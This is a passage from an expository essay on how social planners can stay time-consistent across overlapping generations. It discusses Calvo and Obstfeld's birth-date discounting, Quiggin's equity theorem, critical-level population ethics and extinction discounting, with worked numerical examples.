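Most governments don't choose how many people are born each year, but they can roughly forecast the number, and their decisions about pensions, schools and debt will affect those people for decades. Economists study such decisions with overlapping-generations models, in which people born at different times are alive at the same time for part of their lives. A planner may want to revise its plan as new people are born, even if nobody can influence the births and the planner counts the unborn from the start.

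### Why the planner changes its plan

*Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld 1985; a version appeared in *Econometrica* in 1988) describes a planner that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, including that of people not yet born. The people in the model give less weight to well-being later in their own lives. The planner respects this impatience, but it must choose which date to discount from.

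It seems natural to discount the utility of living people back to today, because the planner can't change their past, and the utility of unborn people back to their births, when their lives start. Calvo and Obstfeld show that a planner that uses both dates will abandon its own plans.

Suppose Ida is born at date 0 and Jonas at date 1, both will be alive at date 2, and people multiply well-being by 0.9 for each period they have to wait for it. At date 0, the planner gives Ida's well-being at date 2 a weight of 0.81, because it is two periods away, and Jonas's a weight of 0.9, because date 2 is one period after his birth. At date 1, both weights are 0.9, because both people are alive and date 2 is one period away.

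These numbers follow from Calvo and Obstfeld's formula. Let d be the factor by which people discount each period of delay, and g the factor by which the planner discounts each later generation. At date s, the planner weights the date-t well-being of a person born at date v as follows:

- dᵗ⁻ˢ·gᵛ if she has been born by date s
- dᵗ⁻ᵛ·gᵛ if she has not

(The original uses continuous time and also multiplies by the chance that the person is still alive, which is the same in both lines.) The example sets d at 0.9 and g at 1. A different g would change Jonas's weight, but Ida's weight relative to his would still rise by a ninth between the two dates.

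If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner does best by dividing consumption in proportion to the weights. At date 0, it plans to give Ida 9 and Jonas 10 of the 19 units available at date 2. At date 1, it prefers to give them 9.5 each, although it has learned nothing new.

Unlike a re-indexed agent, this planner counts Jonas all along, but Jonas still loses half a unit when he is born. To avoid time inconsistency, the planner must both count future people and give them the same weight relative to everyone else before and after they are born.

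The longer the wait before a birth, the more the planner revises its plan. If Jonas were born at date 10 and Ida were still alive, the planner at date 0 would give her well-being at date 10 a weight of 0.35 and his a weight of 1. It would plan to give him almost three times as much as her. Each period, it would shift the planned split a little towards her, until it reached an equal split at his birth. At date 0, the planner would give up about 11 per cent of what is available at date 10 to bind its later self to the original split, compared with only about 0.14 per cent of what is available at date 2 in the shorter example.

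Calvo and Obstfeld also find a time inconsistency in a 1968 model by the economist Paul Samuelson. His planner adds up the lifetime well-being of everyone born from now on, which leaves out people who are already old. This planner would promise each young generation a comfortable old age. A period later, that generation would no longer count, so the planner would prefer to give it nothing. Samuelson avoided this by making the planner take the consumption of the old as given, but he didn't suggest an institution to enforce the rule.

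### Measuring everyone from birth

Calvo and Obstfeld solve this by discounting each person's well-being back to that person's birth, even if that person is already alive. Ida's well-being at date 2 then has a weight of 0.81 whether the planner decides at date 0 or date 1, because date 2 is two periods after her birth. Jonas's weight is always 0.9, so the planner keeps to the original split.

| Where discounting starts | Weights for Ida and Jonas at date 0 | Weights for Ida and Jonas at date 1 | Split of the 19 units |
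|---|---|---|---|
| Today for the living, birth for the unborn | 0.81 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 and 10, then 9.5 each |
| Birth for everyone | 0.81 and 0.9 | 0.81 and 0.9 | 9 and 10 |
| Today for everyone | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9.5 each |

The same reasoning works for any number of generations. As time passes, part of the well-being in the planner's original sum moves into the past, which no decision can affect. If the planner measures everyone from birth, it will try to maximise the rest of the sum from then on. If a different plan did better from date 1 onwards, the planner could have improved its original plan by switching to that plan at date 1.

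Calvo and Obstfeld concede that it may seem unnatural to discount a living person's well-being back to their birth, which may be long past. Discounting this way also favours the young. With g at 1, someone ten periods old would get 35 per cent as much as a newborn.

Discounting everyone's well-being to today also prevents the revision, and it gives Ida and Jonas equal shares. But it has the same effect as measuring everyone from birth and setting g at 0.9. Jonas's whole life then counts for only 0.9 as much as Ida's, and the life of someone born a period after him counts for 0.81 as much. In Calvo and Obstfeld's model, g also determines how much capital the economy has in the long run, and a planner with a lower g leaves less for later generations. A consistent planner can therefore treat later generations in many different ways, including neglecting them badly.

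### Equal concern for everyone alive

Quiggin (2008), in *Equity between overlapping generations*, argues that a planner who treats all living people equally must give the same weight to everyone, whenever they are born. In the economist John Quiggin's model, each generation lives for two periods, youth and old age, and its lifetime well-being is the sum of the two. He looks for a single ranking of outcomes that meets four conditions:

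- **Pareto:** if at least one generation has a better life and none has a worse one, the outcome is better.
- **Transitivity:** if one outcome is better than another, and that one is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- **Independence:** if a generation fares the same in both outcomes, how well it fares doesn't affect their ranking.
- **Utilitarianism within periods:** if the total well-being of the people alive is higher in at least one period and lower in none, the outcome is better.

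Quiggin proves that any such ranking must compare outcomes by the undiscounted sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. A transfer between people who never meet shows why. Suppose generation 2 is young in period 2, when generation 1 is old, and old in period 3, when generation 3 is young.

1. In period 2, take 1 unit of well-being from generation 1 and give 1.01 to generation 2. Total well-being in that period rises, so this is an improvement.
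2. Take the 1.01 units from generation 2's youth and add 1.02 to its old age. Its life as a whole is better and no one else's changes, so this is also an improvement.
3. In period 3, take the 1.02 units from generation 2 and give 1.03 to generation 3. This is an improvement too, because that period's total rises.

By transitivity, it is better overall for generation 1 to lose 1 unit and generation 3 to gain 1.03. The extra amounts could be arbitrarily small, so well-being must count at least as much for generation 3 as for generation 1. A similar chain in the other direction shows that it can't count more for generation 3.

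The theorem rules out discounting future well-being, a common practice in economics. Quiggin considers a planner who discounts it by 3 per cent a year, with 25 years between generations. The planner gives the lifetime well-being of a fifty-year-old about twice the weight of her child's and four times the weight of her grandchild's, though all three may be alive today. The same rate would justify saving one life now even if doing so were certain to cause 15 deaths a century later.

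The theorem doesn't apply to a re-indexed planner because the planner doesn't have a single ranking. At each date it gives equal weight to everyone alive, which seems to satisfy Quiggin's condition. But the condition also applies to future periods, and today's ranking gives no weight to some of the people who will be alive then. A planner can therefore treat its contemporaries equally at every date and still ignore the unborn, but only if it changes its ranking as they are born.

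Quiggin's result is consistent with Calvo and Obstfeld's, because measuring everyone from birth makes the planner consistent for any value of g, including the value of 1 that Quiggin's conditions require. In the example, his planner would give Ida 9 units and Jonas 10. This is compatible with valuing their lives equally, because Jonas will also get less than younger people when he is older. With g at 1, Ida and Jonas would get equal shares only if people didn't discount their own later lives, and then the planner would have had no reason to revise its plan.

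In the comments on Quiggin's blog post about the result, *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), James B. Shearer asked why the life of someone about to die should count as much as a newborn's. Watson Ladd answered that Quiggin was comparing whole lives, not the years people have left. Ladd also noticed that the proof needed to include a check that the undiscounted sum meets all the conditions, but agreed that the result was true.

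Tim Wilkinson's objection is harder to answer. He pointed out that people may prefer consumption in youth while they are young, but their older selves won't share that preference. At date 2, Ida has no reason to think her present well-being matters less because she was born two periods ago. This again raises Strotz's question of which date's preferences should govern. Measuring from birth gives priority to the youngest self's preferences, which makes the planner consistent but may seem unfair to the old.

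### Populations of any size

If the schedule of births is fixed, the planner can be consistent without deciding whether it is good to create people, because every option contains the same number of lives, even if different people live them. Once a policy can change the number of births, a planner with a single ranking has to compare histories that include an extra person with histories that don't.

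Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, use a critical level, the lifetime well-being at which adding a person, with no effect on anyone else, makes a history neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism sets this level at zero and adds up everyone's well-being. Critical-level utilitarianism chooses a fixed level c, usually above zero, and adds up wᵢ − c for everyone who ever lives.

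Under either function, the parents in Broome's example would not change their minds. Having one child scores 5 − c, having two with the unequal split scores 7 − 2c, and having two with the equal split scores 8 − 2c. The parents should have a second child if c is below 3 and stop at one if c is above 3. They prefer the equal split to the unequal one both before and after the birth, so they don't need an irrevocable trust.

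But they are no longer neutral about creating happy people. Suppose a couple would be 10 units better off without a child, whose life would be worth 60. Total utilitarianism ranks having the child 50 units higher. A critical level of 55 would favour staying childless, but it would also imply that creating someone with a good life worth 40 makes the world worse by 15 units. A critical level makes creation neutral only at one exact level of well-being, whereas Narveson's slogan applies to every good life. (Dasgupta's lower weight for potential people keeps more of the intuition, at the cost of a ranking that changes with the population.)

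Total utilitarianism also implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living ranks higher. For example, 10 billion people with excellent lives worth 80 units each have a total of 800 billion units. A trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the theory ranks the second population higher.

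A positive critical level prevents this, because lives below the level lower the score. With c at 10, the trillion people score −9,000 billion and the 10 billion score 700 billion. But a positive level has another unwelcome implication, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. With c at 30, one person with a terrible life at −30 scores −60, while four people with good lives at 10 each together score −80. The function therefore ranks the world with only the terrible life above the world with the four good ones.

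Blackorby and colleagues prove that no theory can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while meeting certain other conditions. These include never favouring the addition of a person whose life isn't worth living, and ranking options without regard to the well-being of people the choice doesn't affect. They defend a positive critical level and accept the sadistic conclusion.

### The condition on the dead

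Blackorby and Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) made a case for it that takes account of when people live. They studied a planner comparing histories with different numbers of people, birth dates and lengths of life, and proposed a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this condition, if someone's life is over and is the same in both options, how well it went shouldn't affect which option is better. Together with their other conditions, this leads to critical-level utilitarianism, or a version of it that can give extra weight to the worse off.

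Average utilitarianism breaks the condition. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* adapts a case from Parfit in which a parent has a disabled child. If the parent spends money on the child, the parent has 6 units of utility and the child has 5. If the parent instead spends the money on having a second child, the parent has 6, the disabled child 0 and the new child 6. The only other person who has ever lived is Euclid, who died long ago.

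If Euclid's life was worth 4 units, helping the disabled child gives a higher average than having a second child, 5 instead of 4. If it was worth −10, having a second child gives the higher average, 1/2 instead of 1/3. The parent would therefore need to research ancient history to decide. Under critical-level utilitarianism, Euclid adds the same amount to both options, so the parent can ignore him. Helping the disabled child is better if the critical level c is above 1, and having a second child is better if c is below 1.

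The condition lets a planner ignore people who have died, as a re-indexed agent does, without changing its ranking. But the planner can't also ignore the earlier lives of people who are still alive. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* argues that history must matter to some extent for the ranking to be acceptable. If the planner maximised average well-being one year at a time, it might kill the unhappiest people, as PlatypusNinja warned. If it ranks complete histories, killing someone shortens their life but doesn't reduce the number of people who have lived.

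A critical level can cause the same problem. Suppose a woman has 1 unit of well-being a year for 50 years, and the critical level is 2. Her life adds 48 units to the score of the whole history, because the planner subtracts the critical level once. If the planner subtracted it every year instead, she would contribute −1 a year, and the planner would have a reason to kill her. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prove more generally in *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* (2002) that judgements made one period at a time can agree with a ranking of whole histories only if the theory implies the repugnant conclusion. A planner that wants to avoid that conclusion has to judge whole lives, which is much like how the best repairs to the factory agent's values worked.

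The same group of economists argues against giving people less weight because they are born later. In *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) note that a ranking that depends on birth dates can favour changing someone's birth date even when the change makes someone worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a planner discounts each life by 3 per cent for every year before it begins. A person born next year with a life worth 100 units scores about 97. If she were born this year with a life worth 98, she would score the full 98. The planner prefers the earlier birth, although it is worse for her and no better for anyone else.

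### Extinction discounting

Without discounting, however, a planner can't add up well-being over an endless future, because the total may be infinite. Tjalling Koopmans had raised this problem, and it led the economist Kenneth Arrow to conclude, reluctantly, that planners must discount the well-being of later generations.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, reply that humanity will not last for ever. An asteroid or a supervolcano could end it, and the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Their planner multiplies each generation's total well-being by the probability that humanity survives until that generation is born, then maximises the expected sum.

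The justification is a thought experiment in which an impartial person chooses without knowing who she will be. She has an equal chance of being anyone, provided that person's generation comes to exist. The planner therefore gives later people less weight only because they are less likely to exist.

The sum is finite if there are limits to how good or bad a life can be and the expected number of people is finite. For example, if 100 million people are born every year and the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the expected number of future births is about 100 billion. Someone born a century from now has a weight of about 0.9. A planner who discounted by 3 per cent a year would give her a weight of about 0.05.

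Extinction discounting is consistent over time. If humanity survives the next century, the planner divides every later generation's weight by the same 0.9, which leaves its ranking unchanged. This holds even if the yearly risk varies, because the weights depend on the chance of surviving to a particular date, not on distance from the present as in Strotz's model. The planner may change its plan if scientists discover an approaching asteroid, but only because it has new information.

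Arrow also worried that planners who refuse to discount will demand too much from people alive today. Allowing for the risk of extinction does little to answer this, because the risk is low. Suppose giving up 1 unit of well-being now would produce 0.01 units every year for as long as humanity survives. With a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the expected benefit is about 10 units, so the planner should ask for the sacrifice. Discounting at 3 per cent would reduce the benefit to about a third of a unit. Blackorby and colleagues think discounting distorts the planner's aims, so they would instead limit what a planner may demand of the present generation.

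Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern treat the risk of extinction as outside human control but let the planner choose the size of each generation. They assign zero utility to never existing, so their planner is a total utilitarian who allows for the risk that some people will never be born. The planner regards every additional good life as an improvement and will prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives, provided the expected number of people is finite.
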